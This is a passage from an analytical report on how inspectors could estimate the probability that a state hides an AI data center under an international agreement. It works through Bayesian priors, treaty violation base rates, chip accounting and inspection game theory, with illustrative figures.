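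A fixed rotation between the two halves would cover every site in two years, but the state would know when each site was safe from inspection and could adapt to the schedule. If inspectors instead choose sites at random, every candidate site has to be in the draw. If the state can declare a tenth of the sites off limits, those sites become part of u, and the probability cannot fall below 1.1% however the inspectors choose among the rest.

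### Planted test targets

Kishi and Tatsuno proposed measuring an unknown detection probability by scattering "dummies" across the search area before the search begins. These are false objects that give off the same signals as the real one, so the rate at which searchers find them shows how well the sensor works under the actual conditions.

For data centers, the targets might be buildings that a separate team has disguised at locations unknown to the inspectors. Suppose the inspectors begin with no idea of d, search once for 20 such targets, and complete nine clean inspections of the country.

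| Test targets found, out of 20 | Posterior probability after nine clean inspections |
|---|---|
| No test | 1.1% |
| 0 | 7.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.07% |
| 15 | 0.002% |

*Illustrative figures for the running case: prior probability 10%, every value of d equally likely before the test.*

The nine clean inspections become far more convincing if the score is good and lose most of their value if it is zero. Either way, the government learns something that would have taken years to learn from further inspections alone.

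Whether dummy targets are worth using depends on how much assurance the searchers need. In a numerical example with one dummy and a sensor whose performance was very uncertain, Kishi and Tatsuno compared search plans with the same overall chance of success. When the searchers wanted a 95% chance of finding an object that was there, the dummy saved no time. At 99%, the search without it took about 1.5 times as long on average, and at 99.9% about three times as long. If the searchers knew fairly well how their sensor performed, the dummy made almost no difference even at 99.9%. Adding more dummies helped only slightly.

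*ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability* (Tatsuno and Kisi, 1982) found the same pattern with better rules for when to stop. In one example, dummies cut the average search from 13.3 units of time to 4.3 when the required chance of success was nearly 99.9%, but only from 1.22 to 1.16 when it was 87%. Both papers assume the searchers put each dummy back after finding it and immediately forget where it is. Real inspectors would remember a building, so each round would need new dummies.

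The test also depends on the planted targets giving off the same signals as a real facility, and a team can only disguise targets in ways it has thought of. If 20% of real facilities would use some other disguise that hides them from the method, then in the running case the probability that one exists cannot fall below 2.2%, even if the inspectors find every target.

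## What prior probability should the calculation start from?

The 10% prior in the running case is an assumption, and other priors can lead to very different conclusions from the same search.

| Prior probability | Posterior probability after one search with d = 80% | d needed to reach 1% in one search | Independent clean searches with d = 80% needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | None | 0 |
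| 10% | 2.2% | 91% | 2 |
| 50% | 17% | 99% | 3 |
| 90% | 64% | 99.9% | 5 |

*Illustrative figures for a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents, no unresolved false alarms.*

After one search finds nothing, a government that started at 1% has little reason to worry, but one that started at 90% still thinks a hidden data center is more likely than not. Further searches bring the two estimates together only if the searches are independent. If the method can't detect 20% of facilities no matter how often it is repeated, the probability never falls below about 17% for a government that started at 50%, or about 64% for one that started at 90%.

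### Counting past violations

The prior could be based on how often states have broken similar agreements. The IAEA's governing board has formally found six states in breach of their nuclear safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Roughly 185 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, so the rate is 6/185, or 3.2%.

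That count mixes large violations with small ones. Romania is on the list because its new government reported that the old regime had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium. South Korea is not on the list, although it admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a little uranium.

The 3.2% also includes every state that ever violated the treaty, whereas a search is for a facility that exists now. If each violation lasted ten years and each state had been a member for 40 years on average, states were in violation for 60 of 7,400 state-years, or 0.8%.

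Other treaties have had different rates of cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and international investigators have concluded that Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Britain accuses Russia of a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. If that is right, two of the 193 members have violated the treaty. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then ran a secret weapons program with tens of thousands of employees until the early 1990s. If the relevant comparison is with the two superpowers of the time, the rate is one in two.

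| Reference class | Known violators | Rate | Posterior probability after a search with d = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention | 1 or 2 of 193 | 0.5% to 1% | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| Non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6 of about 185 | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| The same, counting only states with a strong motive | 6 of perhaps 20 | 30% | 7.9% |
| The two superpowers under the Biological Weapons Convention | 1 of 2 | 50% | 17% |

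*The figure of 20 states with a strong motive is illustrative.*

An AI agreement would matter most for a few powerful rivals, so the last two rows seem more relevant than the first two, but they are also much less reliable. An analyst who considered every rate equally likely before learning that one of two superpowers cheated could then be 90% confident only that the rate is between 14% and 86%. Analysts already know who cheated when they list the states with a strong motive, so they are likely to include every violator and forget some states that had similar reasons to cheat but did not.

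The same two superpowers also complied with some agreements better than others. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that most observers think both mostly complied with their treaties limiting nuclear weapons, and that there is no clear case of either breaking a nuclear test ban. Those treaties were verified with satellites, seismic sensors or inspections, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Verification probably explains part of the difference, although the superpowers may also have chosen to verify the limits they could most easily accept.

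If verification deters cheating, the best comparison for a new AI agreement may be the early years of nuclear safeguards. Baker finds that the strongest verification system of each type has had no known major failure, but that each grew out of weaker ones. Early nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. An AI inspectorate would probably begin with similar gaps.

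States also choose which treaties to join. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty's members were less likely to want such weapons than states in general. If an AI agreement needs the leading AI powers to join, its members may include the states most tempted to violate it.

All these rates leave out violations that nobody has discovered. To correct for this, analysts can divide the number of known violators by the share of violations that come to light. That share is difficult to estimate. For chip smuggling, Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. It chose that median partly because investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud.

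If 25% of nuclear safeguards violators had been detected, the six known violators would imply a total of 24, or 13% of members. Epoch AI's range would put the rate between 4% and 32%. The higher figures are hard to believe, because a nuclear weapons program is much larger than a smuggling ring and foreign intelligence agencies search much harder for weapons programs. But even if half of all violators have been detected, the rate is 6.5%, twice the figure from known cases.

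### Motive and capacity

A base rate treats a state as an average member of its class. Analysts can instead ask whether this particular state would want to cheat and whether it could. The 10% in the running case might come from a 25% chance that the leadership decides to hide a data center, a 60% chance that it can then obtain 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a 67% chance that it completes the site. The first number is the hardest to estimate, and raising it from 5% to 75% would raise the prior from 2% to 30%.

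Listner and colleagues treat the decision to cheat as a gamble. If the state gains g when it cheats undetected and loses b when inspectors catch it, then, ignoring false alarms, cheating pays on average when

g × β > b × (1 − β)

The prior depends partly on how good the state thinks the search is. A state that expects an 80% chance of detection should cheat only if the gain is more than four times the penalty. If it expects a 50% chance, the gain only has to exceed the penalty.

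A state gains more from a hidden data center when the agreement limits everyone else's computing more strictly. In the AI 2040 scenario, governments keep building monitored data centers, so a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would add only 0.05% to the world's total in early 2029. If an agreement instead cut the world's AI computing to 1 million H100-equivalents, the same site would equal 10% of the legal total and could put its owner far ahead. Analysts should therefore usually start from a higher prior under the stricter agreement, given the same state and the same site.

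One counterargument is that governments might become so convinced that advanced AI would escape human control that they would refuse to build it even in secret. Governments that accepted a very strict agreement would be more likely to hold this view. A commenter on *AI 2040* considers this possible but points out that a government needs to be much more convinced of the danger to hold back when it could cheat unseen than to comply when others are watching.

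China's position behind the United States in the AI race can support either a low or a high prior. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, suggests that China might accept a deal because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. That would also give China a reason not to cheat, since a discovered violation could restart the race. But if China gains whenever the United States slows down, as the reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued, it could sign the deal for that reason and still cheat.

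A state's capacity to build a hidden data center is easier to judge than its motive. The same commenter on AI 2040 expects that the American and Chinese governments could each run a covert project with more computing power and knowledge than any outsider. Lack of capacity is hardly a reason to lower the prior for these two states, but it is probably the main reason to lower it for most others, because they would have to obtain nearly all their chips from abroad.

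### What chip accounting can show

Nuclear inspectors check whether a state's uranium and plutonium match its records. Chips are harder to account for than nuclear materials, which Baker notes are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation.

The best public figures come from Epoch AI. Using its data, Koopmanschap and Barten assign 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to specific companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners who are not named individually, and 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. These figures probably measure computing capacity rather than physical chips, because the total is close to Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

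A single site with all 4.5 million would be 45 times as large as the one in the running case and would draw about 4,500 megawatts, which no state could easily conceal. The remainder is therefore too large to usefully limit the size of a hidden data center. It also isn't evidence that one exists, because most of it could be in ordinary use by companies too small for Epoch AI to list.

The chips that do have a named owner could also be in a hidden data center, because Epoch AI estimated who owned them without tracking them from the factory to a building. It divided Nvidia's sales among the largest buyers using Nvidia's revenue statements, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. For 2025, Epoch AI raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue from about 11% to about 13%, largely because of Meta's spending. The facility in the running case would hold 0.5% of the world's total,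 so it could fit within a correction of that size.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers who owns chips but not where they are. A company could openly own 100,000 chips and keep them in a building that the state has not declared. Its figures for China also exclude smuggled chips. If Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is right, many chips counted under other owners are in China. *September 9, 2026*, a report by the research organization C4ADS (2026), shows that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, so restricted chips also continue to reach China in small numbers.

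Even without any cheating, sales records would not match the chips that inspectors could find running. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming that installation takes three months. The other 4 million, enough for 40 sites like the one in the running case, were mostly waiting to be installed.

These figures stop at the end of 2025, and the stock has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024. If the world's total doubled and the share without a named owner stayed at 22%, the remainder would grow to about 9 million. But that share may fall because ownership is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI finds that the five largest owners held 71% of the world's AI computing in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

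An agreement would give inspectors access to sales records, serial numbers and the chips themselves. Suppose such an audit would leave fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents unexplained in 70% of cases where the state is hiding nothing, but in only 10% of cases where it is hiding the facility in the running case, because it would have to falsify records to keep the total that low. An unexplained total below 100,000 would then lower the probability that the facility exists from 10% to 1.6%, and a larger total would raise it to 25%. Governments could learn as much from such an audit as from a good satellite search, although a state with its own chip factories could add chips that appear in no foreign seller's records.

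### Forecasts and worst cases

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how likely a state is to run a hidden data center under an AI agreement. The AI 2040 scenario puts the chance that a covert project succeeds at less than 10%, which cannot serve as a prior for whether one exists. One reader objected that cheating "seems much more likely than 10%", but was comparing the chance of an attempt with the chance that an attempt would work.

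An inspectorate could ask a panel of experts for the prior, but it would have to combine their answers. If three experts give 1%, 10% and 50%, the average is 20.3%. Averaging the logarithms of their odds instead gives 9.4%, because this method gives less influence to the one high answer. If a search with an 80% chance of detecting a hidden data center finds nothing, the 20.3% prior falls to 4.9% and the 9.4% prior falls to 2.0%.

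A panel that takes the plain average also has to do so before the search. If each expert updates separately and the panel then averages the results, it gets 6.3% instead of 4.9%. That figure is too high because it still weights all three experts equally. The expert who started at 50% gave a null result only a 60% chance, compared with 99% for the expert who started at 1%, so a null result is a reason to give the 50% expert less weight. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 2.0% whether the panel averages before or after the experts update.

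The AI Futures Project largely avoids choosing a prior by planning for the worst case. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group expects the United States and China to locate 98.5% of existing chips and assumes that a rival has hidden the other 1.5% and is using them to train the most dangerous AI it can. The group calculates that the rival would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The agreement therefore has to achieve its purpose within that time.

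This amounts to setting the prior at 100% and checking whether the agreement would still be safe. The advantage is that nobody has to guess at a rival's intentions. But a null result can never lower a prior of 100%, so searching helps the plan only if it also limits how much a rival could be hiding. The plan's safety then depends on the 1.5% and the decade, which are uncertain too. If the hidden share were larger or the rival found a much more efficient way to train AI, a decade might be too long.

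### Counting the same intelligence twice

Analysts who set a prior usually know some of the intelligence already, and they may later count it again as evidence. Suppose they start at 2.7%, and an informant's report that is four times as likely if a facility exists raises the probability to 10%. If they use 10% as the prior and then count the same report again, the probability rises to 31%. A search that had an 80% chance of detecting a facility but found nothing would then lower the probability to 8.2%, instead of the correct 2.2%.

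The calculation can also count the same evidence twice, which makes the final probability too low. A prior of 10% may already be low because intelligence agencies have watched the state for years without finding anything. If the agencies' failure to find anything is then listed as evidence alongside the inspection results, it lowers the probability a second time.

The mistake is easy to miss when the prior comes from a model. The AI Futures Project's estimate of how many chips China could divert already leaves out diversions that the United States would clearly notice. An analyst who uses this estimate to judge the state's capacity should therefore count only the chance of detection after the state has acquired the chips. For the earlier three-year project, the probability in the running case then falls to about 4.1% rather than 3.2%.

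Tips about particular places need more care. Baker describes how nuclear inspectors investigate suspect sites after voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. Suppose a tip raises the probability of a hidden facility in the country from 2.7% to 10%, with 7.5 percentage points at the suspect site and 2.5 elsewhere. If inspectors visit the site, have a 95% chance of recognizing a facility there, and find nothing, the probability for the whole country falls to 3.1%. The visit offsets most of the tip's effect but provides almost no information about other locations.

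To avoid these errors, analysts can fix a date for the prior, list the reports that went into it, and exclude those reports from the later evidence. A separate group could also set the prior from public base rates alone, so that all secret intelligence enters the calculation only once, as evidence.

### One prior for every state

An international inspectorate would also have to give all its members the same prior if it were to treat them alike. Listner and colleagues raise this problem but leave open how to obtain such a prior.

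Using the same prior for every state can greatly understate the risk from the most likely violators. Suppose an agreement has 100 members, of which 95 have a 0.5% chance of hiding a facility and five have a 20% chance. The average is about 1.5%. If the inspectorate uses that average for every state, a failed search with an 80% chance of detecting a facility lowers each state's probability to 0.3%. The correct figures are 0.1% for the 95 states and 4.8% for the other five, so the inspectorate would understate the risk from those five by a factor of 16. It would also tend to spread its searches evenly, although the five states account for about two-thirds of the expected number of hidden facilities.

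Still, there are good reasons to treat states equally. A published prior of 20% is close to an accusation, and few governments would join an agreement that began by accusing them. The figure would also depend heavily on intelligence from a few powerful states, which may have their own reasons to present a rival as a cheat. If the prior is wrong, the accused state has little data to challenge it with. Once suspicion is high enough, even good inspections may fail to reassure anyone, as happened with Iraq before the 2003 war.

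Listner and colleagues try to resolve this by applying the same method to every state, so that differences in the results come from the facts about each state. They map the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, and experts grade each step from 0 to 3 for technical difficulty, time and cost. The map for a state without an enrichment plant leaves out the misuse of one, but every map includes the possibility of a secret plant. They call for a process that is transparent, reproducible and standardized.

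For data centers, a formula applied to every state could use the number of chips the state has imported, its spare electricity and its supply of skilled engineers. Inspectors could use the result to justify searching some countries more thoroughly without accusing their governments of dishonesty. The result would not be a full prior, because two states with the same capacity can have very different motives.

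The inspectorate can leave the choice of prior to its member governments and report what the search implies for a range of priors. After a failed search with a detection probability of 80%, it could state that a government whose prior was below 4.8% should now put the probability below 1%, and one whose prior was below 21% should now put it below 5%. The inspectorate would not have to say which government is right, and it would not be accusing anyone.

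Governments would still have to choose a prior before they could act, and a government that wanted to leave the agreement could pick a high one after seeing the result. Recording their priors with a neutral party before the search begins would make this harder. The detection probability also depends on where and how a state would hide a facility, so two governments with different views of the state may disagree about that probability as well as the prior. The inspectorate would then need to report results for a range of detection probabilities as well as priors.

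## What changes when the evader chooses where to hide?

A state that hides a data center can choose the site based on how it expects inspectors to search. The search calculations so far have mostly left this out, treating the data center like a wreck, whose position has nothing to do with the search. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show how much this choice lowers the detection probability. It can also show when the prospect of a search is enough to deter a state from cheating.

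### Three sites and one visit

*The Hide and Seek Game of Von Neumann* (Flood, 1968) describes a game that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1953. The hider picks a cell in a table of numbers, the seeker picks a row or a column, and if that line contains the cell, the hider pays the seeker the number in it. In Flood's example, the hider should choose each cell with probability inversely proportional to its number, so it chooses a cell containing 10 with probability 1/11 and a cell containing 1 with probability 10/11. The hider's expected loss is then 10/11 whichever line the seeker picks.

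The same rule applies when searchers may overlook the target. *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2023) traces this version of the game to a 2014 model by Gal and Casas, in which a predator that reaches its prey's hiding place catches it only with some probability.

Suppose the facility in the running case, if it exists, is at one of three sites, and the inspectors can make one visit. If they visit the right site, they expose the facility with probability dᵢ, which is 90% at site A, 60% at site B and 30% at site C. If the state hides the facility at site i with probability hᵢ, a visit there succeeds with probability hᵢ × dᵢ. The inspectors will go wherever this product is largest, so the state wants to make the largest product as small as possible. It does this by making all three products equal, which requires hᵢ to be proportional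 to 1/dᵢ.

| Site | Chance that a visit exposes a facility there (d) | 1/d | Chance that the state hides there | Chance that a visit succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1.11 | 18% | 16% |
| B | 60% | 1.67 | 27% | 16% |
| C | 30% | 3.33 | 55% | 16% |

*Illustrative figures, given that a facility exists.*

The detection probability is 16.4% wherever the inspectors go, which is 1 divided by the sum of the 1/d column. The percentages describe the best prediction the inspectors can make of the state's choice. The state builds its data center only once, so it need not actually choose by lottery.

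An inspector who assumed the three sites were equally likely hiding places would visit A, where detection is easiest, and claim a detection probability of 0.9/3, or 30%.

| Where the inspectors go | Where the state hides | Detection probability | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each site equally likely | 30% | 7.2% |
| A | 18% A, 27% B, 55% C | 16.4% | 8.5% |
| A | B or C, because it expects a visit to A | 0% | 10% |
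| 18% A, 27% B, 55% C | Anywhere | 16.4% | 8.5% |

*Illustrative figures for the running case: prior probability 10%, no unresolved false alarms.*

If analysts calculate the detection probability as though the state ignored the search when choosing a site, they will overstate how much a failed search should reassure them about a state that chose carefully. Rules for dividing search effort between regions can lead to the same error if the map of likely locations ignores how the state would react to the search. Analysts can correct for this by assigning a higher probability on the map to places where their search methods are weak.

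The last row of the table shows the inspectors' best plan, which is to choose a site at random with the same probabilities as the state. More than half of their visits then go to the site where they are least likely to notice anything, because if they went there less often, the state would hide there more. This plan gives them a 16.4% chance of detection wherever the facility is, so they don't have to guess the state's intentions.

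When the evader chooses where to hide, different improvements in detection become most useful. Against an indifferent target, raising the detection probability at A from 90% to 100% would raise the overall probability of detection from 30% to 33%, and raising it at C from 30% to 40% would not change the overall probability. Against a state that chooses its site, the improvement at A raises the overall probability only from 16.4% to 16.7%, while the improvement at C raises it to 18.9%.

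### More than one visit

Bahamondes and Dahan were thinking of police who send several teams to different warehouses at once, and their model allows at most one inspection of each place. With two visits in the example, the inspectors should always go to C and divide the other visit between A and B. The state's best reply is to hide at C, where the detection probability is 30%. A third visit does not raise that probability, because the inspectors already visit C every time. To raise it, they would need a better method at C or a second visit there that does not repeat the mistakes of the first.

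In another family of games, the searcher keeps looking until they find the hidden object, and the hider tries to make the search last as long as possible. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) traces the version with boxes to Bram in 1963. Isaacs described search games in open regions two years later, Gal extended them to networks in 1979, and Alpern and Gal wrote a standard book on the theory. Gal also solved a game with a moving hider, who should go to a random place, stay there for a moderate time and then move to another, which a 100-megawatt data center cannot do.

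Suppose there are ten identical sites, and inspectors always find the facility when they visit the right one. If they follow a fixed order that the state knows, the state will choose the tenth site. If they instead start at a random site and go around all ten in a circle, they need 5.5 visits on average, wherever the facility is. They only need to randomize the starting point because the facility stays where it is. If a visit to the right site has a 60% chance of finding the facility, Lidbetter's formula gives an average of about 12 visits.

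*Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) notes that a hider prefers a box that takes a long time to search and where the hider is easy to overlook. The natural rule is to hide in each box with probability proportional to its search time divided by its detection probability. Under this rule, if site C took twice as long to inspect as the others, the state would hide there 71% of the time instead of 55%.

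This rule is exact when every box has the same detection probability, but otherwise it may be only an approximation. Lidbetter gives an example with two boxes whose detection probabilities are 1/2 and 15/16. The rule puts the object in the harder box 65% of the time. The searcher's best response then takes at least 2.53 looks on average to find an object in the harder box, but at most 2.33 to find one in the easier box. The hider would therefore do better to use the harder box even more often. This error hardly matters for an inspectorate, because its detection probabilities will be much less certain than the rule.

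### A few inspections over many periods

A state can choose when to cheat as well as where. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line or earth tremors that might be nuclear tests. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes Dresher's game and extends it. In the game, the inspector has m inspections to use over n periods. The state can count the inspections as they happen and will violate the agreement at most once. An inspection in the same period as the violation always exposes it, but a later one reveals nothing.

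Let an undetected violation be worth −1 to the inspector, a detected one +1 and full compliance 0, with the opposite values for the state. Write v(n, m) for the inspector's expected result when both sides play well. If the inspector can inspect in every remaining period, the state complies and v is 0. If no inspections remain, the state violates safely and v is −1. In between, the inspector inspects with the probability p that leaves the state with nothing to gain from either choice:

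p × v(n−1, m−1) + (1 − p) × v(n−1, m) = p − (1 − p)

The left side is the result if the state complies for now, and the right side is the result if it violates now. Solving for p and substituting it back gives the recursion:

v(n, m) = [v(n−1, m) + v(n−1, m−1)] / [2 + v(n−1, m) − v(n−1, m−1)]

Suppose the inspector scores 1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if none occurs. With two periods and one inspection, the inspector's best strategy is to inspect in the first period with probability p = 1/3, which gives an expected score v of −1/3 if the evader also plays optimally. With twelve periods, v is −0.85 for one inspection, −0.55 for three and −0.18 for six.

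In the two-period game, the inspector saves the inspection for the second period two-thirds of the time, because the state can cheat without risk once the inspection is used. The state violates in the first period with probability 1/3. If it complies and then sees the inspector use the inspection, it violates in the second period. The state therefore violates in five cases out of nine, and the inspector catches it in one of those five, so the probability of detecting a violation is 20%. An analyst who assumed that a violation was equally likely in either period would estimate 50%. In the running case, where the prior probability is 10%, a null result would lower the probability to 8.2% with the 20% figure and to 5.3% with the 50% figure.

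Dresher's game fits a brief act that leaves no trace, such as a delivery of chips, better than it fits a building, because an inspection in September can still expose a data center that a state finished in March. But a state still gains an advantage by counting inspections under any agreement that allows a known number of visits per year.

Later researchers built a large field on this game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its uses in arms control, accounting and environmental protection. It treats an inspection as a statistical test that can miss violations or raise false alarms, but in which the inspected party can manipulate the data. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines the ideal inspection scheme as one that leads the inspected party to obey the rules, which is a different aim from finding violations.

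### How much detection is enough to deter?

Solving the earlier comparison between g, a state's gain from an undetected violation, and b, its loss from exposure, gives the detection probability that deters. Cheating does not pay when

d > g / (g + b)

If exposure costs four times as much as success is worth, a detection probability just above 20% is enough.

| Loss from exposure | Detection probability needed to deter | Posterior probability after a null result at that d |
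|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the gain | 80% | 2.2% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 5.3% |
| 4 times the gain | 20% | 8.2% |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 9.1% |

*Illustrative figures for the running case, if the prior probability stays at 10%.*

The last column shows that a search can deter a state even when finding nothing is weak evidence that no hidden data center exists. For example, a search with a 20% chance of success may deter a state completely, yet its null result is very weak evidence. A government that is confident after such a search must be relying on its belief that the state was deterred. It can legitimately include that belief in the prior probability, but it should know that its confidence then rests on an argument about motives and hardly at all on the search result.

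A search can also be informative without deterring construction. If intelligence agencies secretly have an 80% chance of detecting a facility, finding nothing lowers the probability that one exists to 2.2%, but a method the state does not know about cannot deter it. A search announced after the state has finished building cannot deter construction either, although it may persuade the state to shut the site down.

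In the deterrence condition, d must be the detection probability at the place the state would choose. With the three sites and a loss of four times the gain, the inspector who claimed 30% would conclude that the state would lose on average by cheating. At the true figure of 16.4%, the state gains 0.18g on average by cheating. A second visit would raise the detection probability to 30%, and the state would then expect to lose 0.5g.

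*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* examines how little effort an inspectorate needs to deter two states at once when inspections sometimes miss violations. The inspectorate should divide its effort between both states if returns to effort diminish from the start, but concentrate on one state chosen at random if returns increase. For example, suppose a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter each state. Under the random-search formula, which has diminishing returns, deterring both takes 0.45 units of effort split equally, or 0.51 units spent on one state chosen by coin toss.

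### Acquisition-path analysis

The most detailed proposal to use these ideas in nuclear inspections is acquisition-path analysis, which Listner and colleagues use to map each state's possible routes to a weapon. At each step on a map, the state diverts material from a declared plant, misuses such a plant, imports material secretly or processes it at a secret site. Software finds every complete route on the map, including unattractive ones, because a state may prefer a difficult route that nobody watches.

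A step's length is the average of the experts' grades for its difficulty, time and cost, and a route's length is the sum of its steps' lengths. The shortest route is the most attractive and has a gain of 1. The gain from any other route is the shortest route's length divided by its own. Suppose three ways of equipping a hidden data center have lengths of 2, 3 and 4, and so gains of 1, 0.67 and 0.5. If the state loses 2 when it is exposed, deterring it requires a detection probability above 33% on the first route, 25% on the second and 20% on the third. An inspectorate therefore has to watch all three routes, but it can watch the longer ones less closely.

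The model multiplies the miss probabilities of all the measures that cover a route, as if they were independent. It also includes false alarms, which cost both sides something even when the state complies. If a false alarm costs the state f and occurs with probability α, compliance brings the state −fα instead of zero. Cheating then fails to pay only when

d > (g + fα) / (g + b)

False alarms raise the required detection probability, because a state that expects to be accused anyway has less reason to comply. With b at 4g, f equal to g and α at 10%, the required probability rises from 20% to 22%. If half of all inspections of innocent states produced false alarms, it would be 30%.

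A computer then looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of plans that neither side can improve by changing its own plan alone. Listner and colleagues measure the effectiveness of the inspections by the inspectorate's expected result in that equilibrium:

E = 100% + H

H is zero if the state complies and no false alarm occurs, and −1 if the state is certain to cheat and the inspectors have no chance of detecting it. Detected violations and false alarms give values in between. The inspectorate can repeat the calculation for different budgets to look for the cheapest plan that leads the state to comply.

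Effectiveness can change suddenly when the detection probability crosses the threshold that deters cheating, which is 22% in the example. In a case with one route and one inspection plan, the inspectorate might lose 0.5 from a detected violation and 0.2 from a false alarm. At a detection probability of 21%, the state cheats and effectiveness is about 10%. At 23%, it complies and effectiveness is 98%. If the prior probability stayed at 10%, the same change would lower the posterior probability after a failed search only from 8.1% to 7.9%. Effectiveness here measures whether a rational state would cheat, so it cannot replace the detection probability in Bayes' rule.

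### What if the payoffs are wrong?

The sudden change is also a weakness. If the state loses 3g instead of 4g when exposed, the threshold in that example is 27.5%, and the effectiveness of the plan with a 23% chance of detection falls from 98% to about 12%. Nobody can measure g or b. Listner and colleagues let analysts choose the inspectorate's payoffs freely as long as the order of preference stays the same, and they acknowledge that the parameters' effect on the results is "very complex."

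The gains are scaled so that the best route always has a gain of 1, which assumes that a state that desperately wants a weapon gains as much from its best route as a state that barely wants one. Analysts can represent this difference in motivation only through the penalties, which they also have to guess.

Some states may not fear exposure, and no detection probability below 100% would deter them. North Korea showed its enrichment plant at Yongbyon to American visitors. A government that expected a decisive advantage from advanced AI might consider success nine times as good as exposure is bad, and deterring it would require a detection probability above 90%. Deterrence also depends on what the state believes the detection probability to be. If inspectors have an 80% chance of finding a facility but the state thinks they have a 5% chance, it may cheat and would then probably get caught.

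The best reply to these objections is to separate the results that depend on payoffs from the rest. The inspectors' guarantee of 16.4% in the first example depends only on the detection probabilities at the three sites. It holds even if the state is reckless, badly informed or irrational, and a poor choice of site can only make detection more likely. The deterrence condition depends on payoffs, so an inspectorate should present it as a range. It could say that a detection probability of 50% deters any state that would lose more from exposure than it would gain from success, and leave governments to judge whether that describes the state in question.

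### The prior as a result of the game

If the quality of a search affects whether a state cheats, analysts cannot set the prior probability of cheating before they know how good the search will be. O'Neill modeled this in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (1991), with an observer who does not know how much the other side wants to cheat. An indicator reads either "guilty" or "innocent," and the other side knows how accurate it is.

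| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Reads "guilty" if the state cheats | 30% | 76% |
| Reads "guilty" if it complies | 20% | 10% |
| Probability that the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| The same, after an "innocent" reading | 50% | 3% |
| The same, after a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |

*From O'Neill's example.*

After an "innocent" reading, the probability is 50% with the original indicator and 3% with the improved one. If the prior had stayed at 53%, the improved indicator would have lowered the probability only to 23%. The further drop to 3% comes from deterrence, which lowers the prior. An analyst who keeps the old prior after a well-publicized improvement in the search will therefore be too suspicious.

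The same example explains why an alarm from a better system can be less convincing. After a "guilty" reading, the probability of a violation is only 50% with the better indicator, down from 63% with the weaker one, because so few states would cheat against the better one. O'Neill was answering Reagan administration officials who wanted arms treaties whose verification left little room for ambiguous evidence. He argued that they were judging verification by how certain it made the observer feel, even though the better system in his example reduced cheating and gave the observer better results.

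But better detection can also increase cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, an improved indicator makes the observer more careful about accusing. The chance of a false accusation falls by 13.5 percentage points and the chance of a correct one by about 0.5 points. The probability of cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%, but both sides still prefer the improved indicator.

Deriving the prior from a game still requires guesswork, because the analyst has to guess the payoffs instead. In the two-period game, the state cheats with a probability of 56%, but this falls to 31% if a detected violation matters four times as much to both sides. Few analysts would accept either number for a real state without other evidence. The game is more useful for estimating how a prior should change when the search or the penalty changes than for setting the prior.

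O'Neill's model also applies to arguments about unlikely hiding places. In 1979, an American satellite recorded a flash that might have been a nuclear test in the ocean near southern Africa. A state could have chosen that area because the sea was rough, though some people thought it was too rough for a test. In the model, any extra burden that a violator bears whether or not it is caught makes a violation less likely. Very high construction costs at a site should therefore lower the probability of a hidden data center there, unless the site also makes detection less likely. Analysts would have to add that effect separately.

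### Announcing random inspections

Inspectors can do better in these games by announcing in advance the probability of an inspection in each period. Michael Maschler showed this for Dresher's game in 1966, and von Stengel extends the result. The inspector commits to a random schedule, drawn with a device that the state can check, such as a roulette wheel, but the state does not know the outcome of the draw.

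The probabilities are the same as before, but the state's behavior changes. At those probabilities, cheating and complying are worth the same to the state, so the inspector can make complying the better choice by slightly raising the chance of an inspection. The state then complies as long as any inspections remain. Suppose that in the two-period game a detected violation is half as bad for the inspector as an undetected one, because the agreement has still failed. The announcement then cuts the inspector's expected loss from 0.67 to 0.33.

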